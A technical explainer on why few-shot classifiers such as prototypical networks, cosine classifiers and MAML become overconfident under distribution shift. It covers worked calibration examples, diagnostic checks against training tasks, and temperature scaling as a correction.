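Take two equally common classes, $a$ and $b$, whose feature vectors form round Gaussian clouds with means $\mu_a$ and $\mu_b$ and the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. For a query with feature vector $z$, Bayes' rule gives the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

$$\log\frac{P(a \mid z)}{P(b \mid z)} = \frac{\|z-\mu_b\|^2 - \|z-\mu_a\|^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

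A prototypical network computes the same difference of squared distances but doesn't divide it by anything, so its log-odds are right only if $2\sigma^2 = 1$. Meta-training pushes the features towards that variance, because the extractor can scale all its outputs up or down and the expected log loss is lowest when the probabilities are correct. Some versions, such as *TADAM* (Oreshkin, Rodriguez and Lacoste, 2018), multiply the distances by a learned scale $\alpha$ before the softmax, and the right value of $\alpha$ is then $1/(2\sigma^2)$.

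In both versions the scale is a compromise between the spreads of the training classes, and a plain prototypical network does nothing to update it on a new task. Suppose the new classes have four times the variance. The correct log-odds are then a quarter of the reported ones, so a reported 95% should be about 68%:

$$\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} = 2.94, \qquad \frac{2.94}{4} = 0.74, \qquad \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.74}} \approx 0.68$$

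The error can be larger with more classes. For the query with squared distances of 2, 3, 5, 6 and 8, the classifier reports a confidence of 0.70 when it should report 0.35.

### Why spread matters more than separation

An unfamiliar task can be harder because each class is more spread out or because the classes are closer together. Both changes reduce accuracy, but under this model only the greater spread causes overconfidence.

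Suppose the means of two training classes are two standard deviations apart, and each prototype sits exactly on its class mean. The table compares this task with two kinds of harder task.

| Task | Accuracy | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Like the training classes | 84% | 84% |
| Four times the variance, same distance between means | 69% | 88% |
| Same variance, half the distance between means | 69% | 69% |

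In the second row, mean confidence rises while accuracy falls by 15 points. The wider clouds put more queries far from the boundary, often on the wrong side, and the network treats that distance as strong evidence. In the third row, the queries cluster near the boundary, so the differences between their distances shrink and confidence falls by the right amount.

This may be why the prototypical network that moved from miniImageNet to birds lost 12 points of accuracy but still had an ECE of 0.009. Its features may have placed the bird species close together without spreading each one out much more than a training class. That's a guess, since we can't tell from the ECE which of the two changes occurred.

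The most relevant measurements come from Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*. They trained ordinary classifiers on between 5 and 60 classes and then measured how tightly the features of other classes clustered. Their measure divides the spread within two classes by the squared distance between their means:

$$V(a,b) = \frac{\text{Var}(a) + \text{Var}(b)}{2\,\|\mu_a - \mu_b\|^2}$$

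On three of their four datasets, including miniImageNet, $V$ was considerably larger for new classes than for training classes. The exception was EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters. Training on more classes reduced $V$ on the new ones, so variety in the training classes seems to help. But $V$ is a ratio. Quadrupling the variance and halving the distance between the means both multiply it by four, and only one of them makes the classifier overconfident. The result therefore explains why accuracy drops on new classes, but it leaves open how much confidence goes wrong. (These networks also didn't go through meta-training, which may produce different features.)

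Real features don't follow spherical Gaussian distributions. Hou and Sato (2021), in *A Closer Look at Prototype Classifier for Few-shot Image Classification*, found that in an ordinary classifier each class stretches out along the direction of its own mean, while prototypical training keeps it more compact. When a class is wider in some directions than in others, the variance along the line between two prototypes is what matters for that pair of classes. If one class in a task is much wider than another, no single scale is right for both.

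### Too few support examples

So far the prototypes have been in exactly the right place. In practice the network estimates each one from $K$ support examples. Suppose that, before anyone sees the support set, every position for a class mean is equally plausible (a flat prior), and that the variance $\sigma^2$ is known. The best prediction for a query of class $a$ is then centred on the prototype $c_a$, with the class variance multiplied by the same $1 + 1/K$ that explained the accuracy losses at fewer shots:

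$$z \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(c_a,\; \sigma^2\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{K}\right) I\right)$$

For confidence, this means that the right divisor for the difference in squared distances is $2\sigma^2(1 + 1/K)$, which is $2.4\sigma^2$ at five shots and $4\sigma^2$ at one. A network that learned its scale on 5-shot tasks will therefore report log-odds that are $4/2.4 = 1.67$ times too large on 1-shot tasks. A true 85% becomes a reported 95%:

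$$\ln\frac{0.85}{0.15} = 1.73, \qquad 1.73 \times 1.67 = 2.89, \qquad \frac{1}{1+e^{-2.89}} \approx 0.95$$

If the network trains with one example per class and the user supplies five, the classifier is underconfident instead, reporting about 85% when the true probability is 95%. Snell and colleagues recommend using the same number of examples per class in training and testing because it usually gives the best accuracy, and calibration is a second reason to do so.

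The distances alone do not indicate when a prediction is unreliable. Cao and colleagues show that, for two classes with equal covariance, the average reported log-odds in favour of the true class is $\|\mu_a - \mu_b\|^2$ regardless of the number of shots. Fewer shots increase the scatter around this average, so confident mistakes become more common.

That scatter can be very large. In *Diagnosing and Remedying Shot Sensitivity with Cosine Few-Shot Learners*, Wertheimer, Tang and Hariharan (2022) trained a prototypical network on 32-shot tasks and tested it on 5-way 1-shot tasks with photographs of animal and plant species. They then replaced the support images with others of the same classes and counted how many predictions stayed the same. Only 32% did, compared with 48% for a network trained on 4-shot tasks. If a query gets the right label from a fraction $q$ of possible support sets, two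 random support sets agree on it with probability at least $q^2$, so with 32% agreement, average accuracy can't exceed $\sqrt{0.32} \approx 57\%$. Wertheimer and colleagues didn't measure confidence, but any mean confidence above 57% on those tasks would have been overconfidence. By the formula above, the network's log-odds would have been about 1.9 times too large.

The two errors multiply. If a network that trained at five shots meets one-shot tasks whose classes also have four times the variance, its log-odds are 6.7 times too large, and a reported 95% should be about 61%. In general, the log-odds are too large by the factor

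$$r = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{new}}\,(1 + 1/K_{\text{new}})}{\sigma^2_{\text{train}}\,(1 + 1/K_{\text{train}})}$$

Under the model, a temperature of $r$ would remove the error exactly. But $r$ differs from task to task, and a few images provide little evidence about $\sigma^2_{\text{new}}$, so some methods learn a prior over class variance.

### Queries far from every prototype

It would be natural to expect a distance-based classifier to become unsure about a query that is far from all of its prototypes. It doesn't, because most of the distance cancels out. Snell and colleagues expand the squared distance as

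$$-\|z - c_k\|^2 = -\|z\|^2 + 2c_k^\top z - \|c_k\|^2$$

The term $-\|z\|^2$ is the same for every class, so the softmax removes it. What remains is a linear function of the query's features, with weights $2c_k$ and an intercept $-\|c_k\|^2$. For two classes, the log-odds simplify to

$$2\,(c_a - c_b)^\top\left(z - \frac{c_a + c_b}{2}\right)$$

With the two prototypes at $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$, the log-odds are four times the query's first coordinate. A query at $(0.5, 0)$, close to the first prototype, gets a confidence of 0.88. A query at $(10, 0)$ has squared distances of 81 and 121, so its log-odds are 40 and its confidence is 1 to many decimal places, although it is far from both prototypes. A query at $(0.5, 100)$ is even farther away but gets 0.88, the same as the query at $(0.5, 0)$. Confidence depends only on the query's distance from the midpoint between the prototypes, measured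 along the line through them, and it increases with that distance.

The linear rule also means that a theorem about ordinary neural networks applies to prototypical networks. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) considers networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear (plus a constant) in each. If an input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, it eventually stays in one region, where the gaps between the logits grow in proportion to the multiplier. Under a mild condition on the weights, confidence then approaches 1 for almost every starting input. Once the support set is fixed, a prototypical network with a ReLU extractor is a classifier of this type. Temperature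 scaling doesn't prevent the overconfidence, because the gaps still grow without limit after the logits are divided by a fixed temperature.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to images because pixel values have a maximum, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge. But the mechanism also works at finite distances, when an unfamiliar image produces a feature vector only a few times farther along the line between two prototypes than a typical training image would.

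Hein and colleagues also prove that radial basis function networks behave in the opposite way, with probabilities that become uniform far from the training data. The logits of these networks are weighted sums of terms like $e^{-\gamma\|x - x_l\|^2}$, where the $x_l$ are training examples. Far from every example, all these terms vanish and the logits become equal. The prototypical network instead uses as its logit the negative distance itself, whose magnitude can grow without limit. Another solution is to keep the linear logits and add an extra class whose probability dominates far from the data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that this works for ReLU networks.

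### Cosine similarity has a limit, but often a high one

A cosine classifier compares only directions. It divides the query and each prototype by their lengths, takes their inner product, and multiplies it by a scale $s$ before the softmax. Each logit lies between $-s$ and $s$, so confidence can't keep rising indefinitely as a query moves away from the data.

How much protection this gives depends on $s$. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *AdaCos*, a paper on face recognition, calculate the highest possible confidence when similarities range from 0 to 1, as they found in practice. With $N$ classes it is

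$$\frac{e^s}{e^s + N - 1}$$

For five classes, the limit on confidence rises from 0.40 without scaling to 0.97 at a scale of 5 and above 0.999 at 10. Learned scales can be far higher. In *Domain-incremental audio classification using domain-specific experts and prototype classifier* (2026), a ten-class sound classifier learned a scale of roughly 125 to 200. At 125, a lead of 0.03 in similarity over another class gives log-odds of 3.75, or a probability of 98% in a two-class comparison, so the limit no longer usefully restricts confidence.

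Large scales also improve training. Snell and colleagues found cosine similarity much less accurate than squared distance. Oreshkin and colleagues attribute the difference to scaling, since a learned scale removed most or all of it. Modern cosine classifiers therefore usually have a learned scale, which comes from the training classes, as it does in a prototypical network.

The number of shots affects cosine classifiers differently. Kim and Baek (2026), in *Teaching Students to Stand on Their Own*, note that averaging only a few unit-length vectors gives a prototype that is too long, because the differences between individual images haven't averaged out. Rescaling it to unit length then reduces its similarity to queries. Suppose two images of the same class have an average similarity of 0.5. A query's expected similarity to its own prototype is then about 0.71 with unlimited support images,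 0.65 with five and 0.50 with one. Similarities to other classes shrink by the same proportion, so going from five shots to one reduces the expected log-odds by about 23%, even with the same scale. Log-odds should fall when there are fewer support images, but with squared distance their average stays the same.

Kim and Baek study a model that keeps its original classes, which have many images, and adds new ones from five images each. The new prototypes have consistently lower similarities, so the model tends to predict the old classes instead. A single temperature can't fix this, so they use how alike each class's support images are to estimate the similarity it has lost, and then restore it.

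### When the length of a vector sets the confidence

Some classifiers skip the normalisation and use the plain inner product between query and prototype as the logit. Mattos and Silva (2026), in *MOCHI*, describe this as common in graph foundation models, which are pretrained on many networks of linked items, such as papers and their citations, and then label items in new networks from a few examples. The logit is

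$$z^\top c_k = \|z\|\,\|c_k\|\cos\theta_k$$

where $\theta_k$ is the angle between the two vectors. Doubling the length of the query doubles every log-odds value. A two-class query with a confidence of 0.73 would go to 0.88, and to 0.98 at four times the length, with no new evidence about its class. In many of these models length reflects how many links an item has, growing roughly with the square root of that number. A paper with 160 citations would thus get four times the log-odds of one with 10 that points in the same direction.

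The length and position of the prototypes cause a separate error, which Mattos and Silva tested on synthetic data. They generated 500 points in five classes and 64 dimensions, repeated each experiment with 20 random seeds, and compared three classifiers. In the first experiment, they shifted all the points by the same vector $t$. This leaves the distances between points unchanged but adds $t^\top c_k$ to the logit of class $k$, which favours some classes over others. In the second, they placed the classes at different distances from the origin, so that some prototypes were longer.

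| Classifier | ECE, shifted features | ECE, varying radius |
|---|---|---|
| Inner-product prototypes | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| The same, after temperature scaling | about 0.22 | about 0.08 |
| Ridge logistic regression | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Temperature scaling only halves the error on the shifted features because it divides all the logits by one number, whereas the shift adds a different amount to each class's logit. Mattos and Silva also chose the temperature on the support set, whose points sit unusually close to the prototypes because the prototypes were computed from those points. Ridge logistic regression uses the support set to learn a weight vector and an intercept for each class, with a penalty on large weights, and the intercepts can offset the shift.

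As with per-task scores, even a perfectly calibrated classifier would have an ECE much higher than 0.001 on 500 points if many of its answers were uncertain. A score this low is plausible only if nearly every answer was right at a confidence close to 1. The experiment therefore shows that the classes were easy to separate and that the inner-product rule was at fault. It does not show that ridge logistic regression stays calibrated when classes overlap, as they usually do under distribution mismatch.

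Squared distance avoids both errors. Shifting every vector by $t$ changes neither the distances nor the probabilities, and the intercept $-\|c_k\|^2$ cancels the advantage that a longer prototype would otherwise have. However, squared distance is still sensitive to overall scale, as the inner product is. The table compares the three rules, assuming $s$ stays fixed.

| Change in the features | Squared distance | Inner product | Cosine |
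|---|---|---|---|
| All vectors shift by the same amount | No effect | Favours some classes | Changes the angles |
| All vectors double in length | Log-odds are 4 times as large | Log-odds are 4 times as large | No effect |
| Only the query doubles in length | Log-odds double if the prototypes are equally long | Log-odds double | No effect |
| Largest possible log-odds | Unlimited | Unlimited | $2s$ |

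### Three checks against the training tasks

A practitioner can look for signs of these errors without any query labels. The first step is to draw a few hundred tasks from the training classes, with the same number of classes and shots as the new task, and record three quantities for each. The practitioner can then check whether the new task's values fall within the range of values from the training tasks. Recording the same quantities for tasks from the validation classes shows how much these quantities normally change for new classes from the same source.

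**Within-class spread** is the most informative of the three for squared distance, because it appears directly in the formula for $r$. With $N$ classes and $K$ shots, an estimate is

$$\hat{v} = \frac{1}{N(K-1)}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\sum_{x_i \in S_k}\|f_\phi(x_i) - c_k\|^2$$

If $\hat{v}$ is 1.3 times its typical training value, the log-odds are probably about 1.3 times too large, and a reported 90% should be nearer 84%. This estimate is rough with 25 support images and impossible with one shot, because a single image has no spread. The spread along the lines between prototypes is also worth computing, since a class can widen in directions that don't affect the answer.

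Ratios such as $V$ from Galanti and colleagues and the average distance ratio in *Cross-Domain Cross-Set Few-Shot Learning via Learning Compact and Aligned Representations* (2022) can't replace this check. The distance ratio divides each example's distance to its own prototype by its distance to the nearest other one. Both measures are useful signs of falling accuracy, but doubling the length of every feature vector would quadruple a prototypical network's log-odds without changing either measure.

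**Distance to the nearest prototype** provides information that the softmax discards. If the queries are unusually far from their prototypes but the support images have a normal spread, the two sets probably come from different conditions, or some queries belong to none of the classes. If the query distances and the support spread are both high, the whole task is more spread out. Query distances should be compared with those in training tasks, not with the support distances in the new task. Under the Gaussian model with $K$ shots, the expected squared distance to the class prototype is proportional to $1 - 1/K$ for a support image and $1 + 1/K$ for a query. At five shots, the expected squared distance is therefore 50% larger for queries even without a mismatch.

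*Geometry over Density* (2026), a paper on detecting queries that belong to none of the known classes, sets the baseline differently. Because raw scores have a different scale in each domain, it subtracts the mean of the support set's scores and divides by their standard deviation. This normalization lets one threshold work across domains and picks out unusual queries within a task. But it also removes any change that affects the whole task, which is the kind that makes a learned scale wrong.

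**Feature norms**, the lengths of the feature vectors, take the least computation to check and need no prototypes. *FedLAS* (2026) uses the norm as a stand-in for a network's confidence, on the grounds that it reflects how strongly the network responds to an image regardless of class. In an inner-product classifier, a rise in query norms directly raises confidence. With squared distance, it's better to subtract the average of the task's prototypes from the features before measuring norms, because shifting all of a task's features together changes the raw norms but not the probabilities. A cosine classifier ignores norms, so the warning sign there is an unusually low norm, which means the extractor has responded weakly to the image and the vector's direction may be mostly noise.

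## Tracing overconfidence in classifiers adapted by gradient steps

A fixed scale makes prototypical networks overconfident, but MAML and other optimisation-based methods can become overconfident even though they adjust their weights to each new task. They fit only the labels of the support images, and a network can nearly always classify 25 support images perfectly. After that, any further drop in the support loss comes from higher confidence in those images, whether or not the network classifies the queries correctly.

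### Any labels would fit

Suppose a network turns each image into 800 features and only its last layer, a linear classifier, adapts to the task. Because there are far more features than images, the feature vectors of the 25 support images are almost always linearly independent, so for any choice of outputs, some set of weights produces them. The classifier could therefore fit shuffled labels just as well, which makes its support accuracy very weak evidence of its query accuracy.

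On separable data like this, the log loss has no minimum. Doubling a set of weights that separates the classes raises the probability of every support label, and doubling them again raises it further. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that gradient descent on a linear classifier drives the loss to zero only as the weights grow without limit. After many steps $t$, the weights are roughly

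$$w(t) \approx \hat{w}\,\log t$$

where $\hat{w}$ points in the direction that leaves the widest margin between the classes. The predicted class depends only on the direction of $w$, but confidence also depends on its length.

The direction of the weights tends to settle while their length is still growing, as in the simulations in *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics* (Bao, 2026), where the weights came close to the widest-margin direction. (Bao uses the exponential loss, which behaves like the log loss once the classifier fits the data.) Later steps therefore mostly add confidence, but they also slowly widen the margin, which Soudry and colleagues argue can improve accuracy even while the loss on held-out data rises.

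### One step by hand

The smallest case has two support points on a line, a positive example at $+r$ and a negative one at $-r$. A logistic classifier gives a point $x$ log-odds of $wx$ and starts at $w = 0$, so it initially gives both classes 50%. The slope of the average log loss there is $-r/2$, and one step of size $a$ gives

$$w = \frac{ar}{2}, \qquad \text{log-odds at } x = r:\quad \frac{ar^2}{2}$$

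If $ar^2 = 2$, a query at $r$ has log-odds of 1 and a confidence of 73%. In a new domain where every feature vector is twice as long, the same query and the positive support point are both at $2r$. The log-odds rise to 4 and the confidence to 98%, with no change in the predicted class.

Whether 98% is too high depends, as before, on whether the classes spread out or only moved apart. If each class is a Gaussian cloud with variance $\sigma^2$ around its support point, the correct log-odds for the query are $2r^2/\sigma^2$. If the clouds moved apart without widening, the correct log-odds also quadrupled, and the classifier is no worse than before. If the whole feature space stretched, $\sigma$ doubled along with $r$, and the correct log-odds didn't change. The correct probability is then still 73%, so the classifier is overconfident by 25 points. The step size is right only for the spread that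 satisfies $a = 4/\sigma^2$, just as a prototypical network's scale is right for only one spread.

The resemblance also holds with more classes. Kao, Chiu and Chen (2021), in *MAML is a Noisy Contrastive Learner in Classification*, work out what one step does when the last layer starts at zero and the features stay fixed. With $N$ classes and equally many images of each, their update simplifies to

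$$\text{logit}_k = \frac{a}{N}\, f_\phi(x)^\top (c_k - \bar{c})$$

where $c_k$ is the prototype of class $k$ and $\bar{c}$ is the average of all the support features. The $\bar{c}$ term is the same for every class, so the softmax removes it. What remains is the inner-product prototype classifier from the previous section, including its sensitivity to feature length and to shifts. Ordinary MAML starts from a learned last layer instead of zero, which adds a further term to each logit. Kao and colleagues found that setting the layer to zero improved accuracy.

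### More steps, and what meta-training controls

In the two-point example, let $m$ be the log-odds at $r$. Each step changes it by

$$m \leftarrow m + \frac{ar^2}{1 + e^{m}}$$

The increments shrink as the classifier's confidence on the support points rises, but they never reach zero. The table starts from $ar^2 = 2$ and compares the original features with features twice as long.

| Steps | Log-odds, original | Confidence, original | Log-odds, doubled | Confidence, doubled |
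|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 73% | 4.00 | 98.2% |
| 5 | 2.36 | 91% | 4.48 | 98.9% |
| 10 | 3.02 | 95% | 4.86 | 99.2% |
| 100 | 5.30 | 99.5% | 6.75 | 99.9% |

The decision boundary stays at zero, so accuracy never changes. If the classifier's 73% confidence after one step matched its accuracy, it is overconfident by 18 points after five steps and 22 after ten. Feature length affects confidence most in the first few steps. After 100 steps, confidence is close to 1 at either length.

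During meta-training, the query loss limits how much the logits grow. If five steps leave the network too confident about the training queries, that loss is high, and the next update changes the starting weights so that the same five steps produce smaller logits, for example by shortening the features. Finn and colleagues point out that the step size can also be learned, and *How to train your MAML* (2018) learns a separate one for each step. But the starting weights and learned step sizes come from training tasks. A new task supplies no query labels during adaptation, so nothing corrects the logits if its features are longer or more spread out than those in training.

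Suitable settings can differ a lot between datasets. *Towards Understanding Generalization in Gradient-Based Meta-Learning* (2019) uses a step size of 0.1 for handwritten characters and 0.01 for miniImageNet. In the one-step example, a step size ten times larger makes the log-odds ten times larger. The query loss also covers only the steps used in meta-training, so the starting weights in MAML's original miniImageNet test were not optimised for the last five of the ten steps.

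Extra steps don't necessarily worsen other measures of performance. *Does MAML Only Work via Feature Re-use?* (2021) meta-trained a small network with one step and found that its validation error hardly changed between 1 and 32 steps at test time. The experiment didn't measure confidence, which can rise while error stays constant, as in the two-point example.

### Uneven and unfamiliar support sets

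When the loss is an average over the support images, the average logits after one step don't depend on the number of shots. A step size that suits five shots is therefore too large for one and too small for fifty, as with a prototypical network's scale. If the loss is a sum instead, each extra image also enlarges the step. Varying the number of shots during training may help. *Meta-Album* (2023), a benchmark covering many image domains, found that this improved accuracy for MAML but for none of the other methods it tested.

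Class imbalance in the support set changes confidence differently for each class. If we add an intercept to the two-point example, with $r = 1$, $a = 2$ and nine of ten support images positive, one step moves the intercept to 0.8. Confidence then rises from 73% to 86% for a query at $+1$ and falls to 55% for one at $-1$. If the queries are evenly split between the classes, the classifier is overconfident about the common class and underconfident about the rare one. If nine in ten queries are also positive, some increase in confidence about the common class is justified.

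Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Balance*, designed a version of MAML for such tasks. They object that MAML uses the same starting point, step size and number of steps for every task, however many images it has and however unfamiliar it is. Their method adds three sets of variables to the update:

$$\theta_0 = \theta \circ z, \qquad \theta_{j} = \theta_{j-1} - \gamma\,\alpha \sum_{c} \omega_c \nabla L_c(\theta_{j-1})$$

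Here $z$ changes the starting weights for an unfamiliar task, $\gamma$ sets how far each layer moves, and $\omega_c$ weights the loss $L_c$ of class $c$. Another network computes all three from the number, mean and variance of the support examples. The variables are random, so at test time the method averages predictions over several draws, for example ten.

The tests used five classes with between 1 and 50 support images each. After training on miniImageNet, the method reached 71.7% on bird tasks, compared with 65.8% for MAML. After training on a different set of everyday objects, it reached 51.9% on photographs of digits, compared with 45.2% for MAML. The class weights $\omega_c$ account for part of the gain. When the number of images per class changed from ten to between 1 and 50, MAML's accuracy fell from 73.6% to 67.4%, whereas the accuracy of a version with only these weights fell from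 73.4% to 72.9%. Dividing each class's gradient by its number of images worked less well, because it gave the rare classes too much weight.

These results measure accuracy, and calibration could improve or worsen. The learned $\gamma$ grows with the number of images, as calibration also requires. But Lee and colleagues suspect that the random $z$ works partly by increasing the effective step size on unfamiliar tasks. Larger steps raise logits on these tasks, where the classifier is least reliable. Averaging over several draws of $z$, however, lowers confidence wherever the draws disagree. Higher accuracy also reduces overconfidence if confidence stays the same.

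### How far the theory of logistic regression carries over

The best-known theoretical result on this subject applies when there are many examples. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, study logistic regression with $n$ examples and $d$ features, where $n$ is much larger than $d$ and the data follow a logistic model. They prove that the fitted classifier is still overconfident at every confidence level, by an amount roughly proportional to $d/n$. This formula does not apply to $n = 25$ and $d = 800$, because when $n$ is smaller than $d$ the data are separable and no best-fitting weights exist. Bai and colleagues cover this case only briefly, noting that long training pushes the outputs close to 0 or 1.

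A formula from their proof is more useful here, because it applies to any linear classifier on standard Gaussian features, however few examples it learned from. Let $w_\star$ be the true weights, $\hat{w}$ the learned ones and $\psi$ the angle between them. When the classifier reports a probability $p$, the true probability is

$$\mathbb{E}_Z\!\left[\,g\!\left(\frac{\|w_\star\|}{\|\hat{w}\|}\cos\psi\;\ln\frac{p}{1-p} \;+\; \|w_\star\|\sin\psi\; Z\right)\right], \qquad g(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

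where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. Suppose both weight vectors have length 2 but point 60 degrees apart. A reported 90% is then really about 67%, even though the learned weights have the right length. If further steps double their length without changing their direction, a reported 90% is really about 59%. A few examples usually leave a large angle, and every additional step can add length.

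Li and Sur (2025), in *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification*, use the same relationship to correct confidence, reducing it more when the angle is larger. They can estimate the angle from the data, but their guarantee requires $n$ and $d$ to be large and of comparable size, and twenty-five support images are far too few to rely on it.

*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) gives the closest theory to MAML's situation. With noisy labels and more features than examples, gradient descent that runs to convergence has a calibration error that doesn't vanish, while gradient descent that stops at the right time gives probabilities that approach the true ones as the number of examples $n$ grows. The paper's stopping time depends on the true weights, which nobody knows in practice.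 A penalty on large weights is an alternative, since the paper shows that it produces weights within 45 degrees of those from early stopping, but someone still has to choose the penalty's strength.

The mechanism probably carries over to few-shot classifiers, but the size of the error doesn't. These results assume Gaussian features and a linear classifier, and Wu and colleagues start from zero weights. MAML takes five or ten steps from a meta-trained starting point, so it stops far short of convergence. Stopping too early causes underconfidence, which may be why some fine-tuned baselines had such large ECEs in the bird comparison. Many sets of adapted weights would also fit the support images equally well, but MAML keeps only one, which Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2019) call a point estimate in *Uncertainty in Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning using Variational Inference*.

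### Adapting the last layer or the whole network

When new classes come from the same dataset as the training classes, adapting only the last layer of a MAML network gives nearly the same accuracy as adapting every layer. In *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, Raghu et al. (2019) froze all the other layers at test time, and 5-shot accuracy on miniImageNet fell only from 63.1% to 61.0%. Even with nothing frozen, the earlier layers' outputs barely changed during adaptation, so the last-layer calculations above are a reasonable approximation to full MAML for such classes.

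The case for adapting the entire network is stronger in a new domain. *Revisiting Fine-tuning for Few-shot Learning* (2019) reports that one large network's 5-shot accuracy was 15.9 points lower on cross-domain tasks than on same-domain ones. Fine-tuning the entire network reduced that gap to 6.9 points.

The cost is that logits can grow faster. Take one support image with log-odds $f$ and probability $p$ for its correct label. A small step of size $a$ raises the log-odds by about

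$$\Delta f \approx a\,(1-p)\sum_{l}\left\|\frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta_l}\right\|^2$$

where the sum runs over the layers that adapt. Every extra layer adds a term that can't be negative. At the same step size, full fine-tuning therefore makes the network surer of that image at least as quickly as last-layer adaptation does. For queries there is no such guarantee, since a change that helps one image can hurt another.

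Errors from the last layer alone are also easier to correct. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) points out that rescaling a classifier's last layer after training is equivalent to changing its temperature. If the other layers have changed too, the features of some images may have grown much more than others, which no single temperature can reverse. Adapting only the last layer can still leave a classifier overconfident. Snell and Zemel's version of Bayesian MAML adapted only that layer, and its Chaser variant was more than 30 points overconfident on noisy images.

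### Plotting confidence against steps

The most direct check needs labelled images from a held-out domain, one that is neither the source of the training tasks nor the target. Validation classes from the training dataset are a poor substitute because their features are too similar to those of the training classes. The procedure is to sample a few hundred tasks with the target's number of classes and shots, adapt the classifier to each for perhaps 50 steps, and record query accuracy, mean confidence and log loss after every step.

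*Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) made a plot of this kind for a language model learning to answer science questions. When the training questions covered things the model already knew, test accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps while confidence kept rising. When they covered things it didn't know, the two rose together. A few-shot plot can show several patterns:

- **Accuracy is flat and confidence is rising.** The extra steps only inflate the logits. The step with the lowest query log loss is a sensible place to stop.
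- **Both are rising together.** The network is still learning the task, and stopping early would sacrifice accuracy.
- **Confidence is far too high after one step.** Fewer steps can't fix this, so the next thing to try is a smaller step size. Support features much longer than those in training tasks would point to the same cause.
- **Confidence is below accuracy.** The classifier is underconfident, and more or larger steps may help.

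Recording every step is useful because calibration can change abruptly. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) fine-tuned language models for ten epochs and found that one calibration score, PRR, fell by as much as 0.29 from one epoch to the next. Repeating the plot on two or three held-out domains shows how much the best stopping point varies between them. If it is step 3 for satellite images and step 20 for birds, a fixed number of steps will probably be wrong for the target domain too.

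One can roughly check for overconfidence on the target task itself. With five classes and five images per class, one can adapt the network to four images from each class, predict the labels of the remaining images, and repeat until every image has been held out once. This gives 25 predictions, each for an image that the network hadn't adapted to. At 80% accuracy, the sampling error is about 8 points, so the check can reveal a 25-point gap between confidence and accuracy but not a 5-point one.

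## Rescaling confidence after training

The simplest way to correct an overconfident classifier is to divide all its logits by one number, the temperature, and change nothing else. Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling cut the ECE of a 110-layer network on 100 classes of small images from 16.5% to 1.3%, and that of a network trained on the 200 bird species in CUB from 9.2% to 1.9%. In both cases, they fitted the temperature on images from the same classes and source as the test images. Someone with a new few-shot task rarely has such images to spare and must fit the temperature on other data. The choice of that data matters more than any detail of the fitting.

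### The procedure

For a few-shot classifier, temperature scaling has four steps:

1. Freeze the meta-trained feature extractor or starting weights.
2. Draw a few hundred calibration tasks with the same number of classes and shots as the target task. On each one, let the classifier adapt to the support set as usual, then store the logits and true label of every query.
3. Find the temperature $T$ that minimises the log loss over all the stored queries.
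4. On a new task, divide the logits by $T$ before the softmax.

If $z_{ik}$ is the logit of class $k$ for query $i$, and $y_i$ is the true class, step 3 is

$$\hat{T} = \arg\min_{T>0}\; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{e^{z_{i y_i}/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_{ik}/T}}$$

If a two-class classifier always gives 95% confidence but is right 80% of the time, its log-odds are 2.94 when they should be 1.39. The best temperature is therefore $2.94/1.39 = 2.12$.

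The temperature $T$ that minimises the log loss is easy to find. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that the log loss is a convex function of $1/T$, so any local minimum is also a global one. Guo and colleagues found the temperature in about ten iterations. The method also works when a program returns only probabilities, because raising each one to the power $1/T$ and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives the same result as dividing the logits by $T$. Instead of minimising the log loss, one can pick the temperature at which mean confidence equals accuracy on the calibration tasks.

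Temperature scaling can't change accuracy, because dividing all the logits by the same positive number keeps them in the same order. With squared distances of 2, 3, 5, 6 and 8, a temperature of 2 lowers the top probability from 0.70 to 0.50 and raises the runner-up's from 0.26 to 0.30, but the classifier still predicts the nearest class.

As *PseudoCal* (2023) points out, correct predictions lower the fitted temperature and wrong ones raise it. The temperature therefore depends on how often and how confidently the classifier is wrong on the calibration tasks. If those tasks are easier than the target task, it will usually be too low.

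### Errors that one temperature can't repair

Some calibration errors differ by class, and a single temperature can't correct each class separately. In Mattos and Silva's shifted-feature experiment, temperature scaling only halved the calibration error.

*On the Role of Dataset Quality and Heterogeneity in Model Confidence* (2020) gives each class its own scale, but the classes of a new few-shot task have no calibration data to fit those scales on. Extra parameters also overfit. Guo and colleagues replaced the temperature with a full matrix and a set of intercepts, which requires 40,200 parameters for 200 bird species. They fitted these on 2,897 images, and the ECE rose from 9.2% to 21.1%.

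Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only correction linear in the logits that never changes the predicted class. Any other linear correction will change some predictions, which could help when the classifier unfairly favours a class but requires checking accuracy again.

Other errors differ by task. In the earlier example of two tasks with a confidence of 0.8 and accuracies of 95% and 65%, a shared temperature of 1 is already optimal. If both tasks have two classes, the best temperature is 0.47 for the first and 2.24 for the second, so moving the shared temperature toward one task's best value makes calibration worse on the other.

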